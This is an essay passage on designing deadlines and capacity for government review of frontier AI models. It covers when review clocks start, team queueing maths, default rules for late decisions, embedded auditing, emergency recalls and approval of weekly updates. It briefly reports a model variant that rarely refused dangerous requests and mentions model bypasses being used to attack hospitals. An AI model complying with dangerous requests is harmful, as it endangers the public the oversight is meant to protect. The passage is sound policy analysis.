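A 30-day deadline means little until the law defines how to count the 30 days. De Mooy observes that the government's handling of GPT-5.6 left undefined when the clock started, what would justify an extension and what would happen when the time ran out. Other kinds of review have had to settle these points.

| | When the clock starts | Time allowed | If the time runs out |
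|---|---|---|---|
| US merger review | When both companies' filings arrive | 30 days, then up to 30 more after the companies answer a request for information | The companies may merge, but the government can still sue |
| US foreign-investment review | When the reviewing committee accepts the filing | 45 days, then a 45-day investigation if needed (15 more in extraordinary cases), then 15 for the president | The companies can generally close at their own risk, and the president may later order a sale |
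| US drug approval before 1962 | When the application was complete | At most 180 days | The drug could go on sale |

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets the waiting periods for mergers, with shorter ones for cash tender offers. The FTC's *Merger Review*, a guide from one of the two agencies that run the system, says the agencies let the vast majority of deals proceed after the preliminary stage. An AI agency could similarly clear minor updates within days and reserve its testers for models with new abilities.

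An agency that can declare a submission incomplete can extend almost any deadline. The FDA did this with thalidomide, a sedative that an American company applied to sell in 1960. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data, and each request restarted the review period. By late 1961 doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Gieringer estimates that American approval could have caused 10,000 or more additional casualties, but argues that the agency was lucky. More laboratory work might well have found nothing, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to show the effect. The delay helped because the drug's use in other countries was already producing evidence of harm. Delaying an AI model that is not in use elsewhere produces no such evidence unless somebody tests it in the meantime.

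When a foreign-investment review is running out of time, companies often get around the statutory time limit by withdrawing their filing and submitting it again, with the committee's agreement. Both sides may prefer this to a refusal, but it means outsiders can learn little from the limit about how long a review will take.

Merger law makes it harder for an agency to prolong a review. The review period starts even if a filing is incomplete, as long as the company explains what is missing. A senior official from outside the case hears complaints that a request for information is excessive, and only a federal court can extend the review beyond the second period. An AI statute could copy these rules, but it would also need one for changes made to a model during the review. OpenAI replaced a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio found that it rarely refused certain dangerous requests. If every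 change restarted the review period, a developer would have a reason to delay fixing such a fault until after approval. A better rule would restart the period only for changes that could make the model more dangerous.

### Too many models for one team

Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and each review occupies one team for 30 days. The reviews would take 600 team-days a year, but even a team with enough staff to work every day supplies only 365. One team would finish 12 reviews in the first year and leave eight models waiting, and the backlog would grow by about eight models every year after that.

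Two teams would supply 730 team-days and be busy 82% of the time, but submissions would still queue because they don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 32 days before a review begins, so a 30-day review takes about two months from submission. A third team cuts the average wait to between three and four days. The three teams would be idle 45% of the time, which is hard to defend in a budget hearing, though they could spend that time retesting models already in use.

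Actual submissions might bunch together more than this. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days apart. Developers could help by telling the agency their launch dates in advance, though they often change those dates. Time off makes the shortage worse. If each team works 240 days a year and a review takes 30 working days, two teams fall permanently behind, and three are about as stretched as two were before.

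### What happens to a late decision

If the agency misses its deadline, the default rule determines which kind of error can result. If the rule allows deployment, a late decision on a dangerous model becomes a false negative. If the rule forbids deployment without approval, a late decision on a safe model is a false positive until the agency approves it.

If we again assume that 5% of submissions are dangerous, the eight models that the single team leaves unreviewed in its first year include, on average, 7.6 safe models and 0.4 dangerous ones. If unreviewed models can be deployed, then about once every two and a half years a dangerous one is deployed without a decision. If they can't, the 7.6 safe models wait in a growing queue.

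By the earlier loss formula, permanently refusing such models would be worthwhile if a dangerous release were more than 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A late approval does less harm than a permanent refusal, so holding a model for a few more weeks can be justified at a lower ratio. A developer can recall only hosted models, so the default should depend on the type of release. A developer should not be able to publish weights just because an agency was slow, but it might reasonably offer a hosted model to a limited group of users if the tests so far had found nothing alarming.

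Officials will also adapt to whichever default applies when the review deadline passes. If the default is release, an agency short of time may refuse a model simply to avoid blame. De Mooy, who favours this default, would restrict the agency to a short list of outcomes, including release with conditions, limited deployment and a fixed-length delay for more evidence, and would require written reasons for each. These options would make a panicked refusal less likely. If the default is to keep the model on hold, the agency needs some other pressure to decide on time, such as a public list of overdue decisions or a refund of the developer's fee.

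### Starting before the model is finished

A single regulator has a queue mainly because it starts work only when it receives the model. Process-based review doesn't delay the launch, because the reviewer approves the procedures before the model exists. But it can miss what is new about a model. For example, Anthropic's February framework had no hacking category when Mythos Preview appeared six weeks later.

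An auditor embedded in the company can test saved copies of the model during training and learn from staff which abilities are improving quickly. If 20 of the 30 days' work could happen during training, the review would delay the launch by only ten days. But the total work wouldn't shrink, and it might grow because the auditor would have to repeat some tests as the model changed. Ball expects AI to make continuous audits practical, but concedes that this will take much technical invention.

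The final check is still necessary, because an auditor who had relied on the weaker early copy of Mythos Preview could have cleared the wrong model. A public agency could also start early if the law gave it access during training, as Salvador's scheme would, but it would still need enough staff to work inside several companies at once.

### When hours matter

Even ten days is too long if attackers are already using a model to break into hospitals. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit for an auditor's referral could also be too long, since a working bypass can spread online in an afternoon. The developer can act fastest because it runs the servers. An agency needs an official on duty at all hours who can directly contact people who know the model and order a recall if the developer refuses to act.

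Sudden recalls also cause harm. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks build their services on frontier models, and that Fable 5's customers learned without warning that the government could switch off a critical supplier. An emergency order should therefore start with the narrowest measure that would work, perhaps blocking one kind of hacking request or suspending certain accounts. The Fable directive ended up cutting off everyone's access to the model.

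An emergency can also require faster approval. During a wave of attacks, defenders may need an unreleased model the same day. The FDA authorised Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use in December 2020, 21 days after the company applied. The agency could move that quickly partly because it had published its requirements beforehand and large trials had already produced the evidence. An AI agency could prepare similarly by vetting hospitals, banks and utilities in advance. In an emergency, it could then let them use a model for a fixed period while the full review continued.

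### Models that change every week

Reviewing each version separately becomes impractical when a developer updates its model weekly. By the time a 30-day review ended, there would be about four newer versions. If one team spent 30 days on each version, a year's 52 versions would take 1,560 team-days, or more than four teams working every day of the year for one developer. Ball expects that weights may eventually change daily, hourly or continuously, and may differ for every user, in which case there would be no single version to submit.

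The agency could instead approve a plan for updates in advance, as the FDA does for some medical devices. The developer would run a fixed set of automated tests on every update and send the results to the reviewer to show that it was keeping to the plan. If a model learns separately from each user, the tests would have to cover a random sample of users' versions, and the plan would have to limit what the model could learn from users.

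Small changes can add up to a large one. If the rule allowed each update to gain up to 5% on some measure of dangerous ability without a review, a developer could make ten weekly gains of 3% and end up 34% above the model the agency had approved. Each update should therefore be compared with the last version that had a full review, not with the previous week's version.
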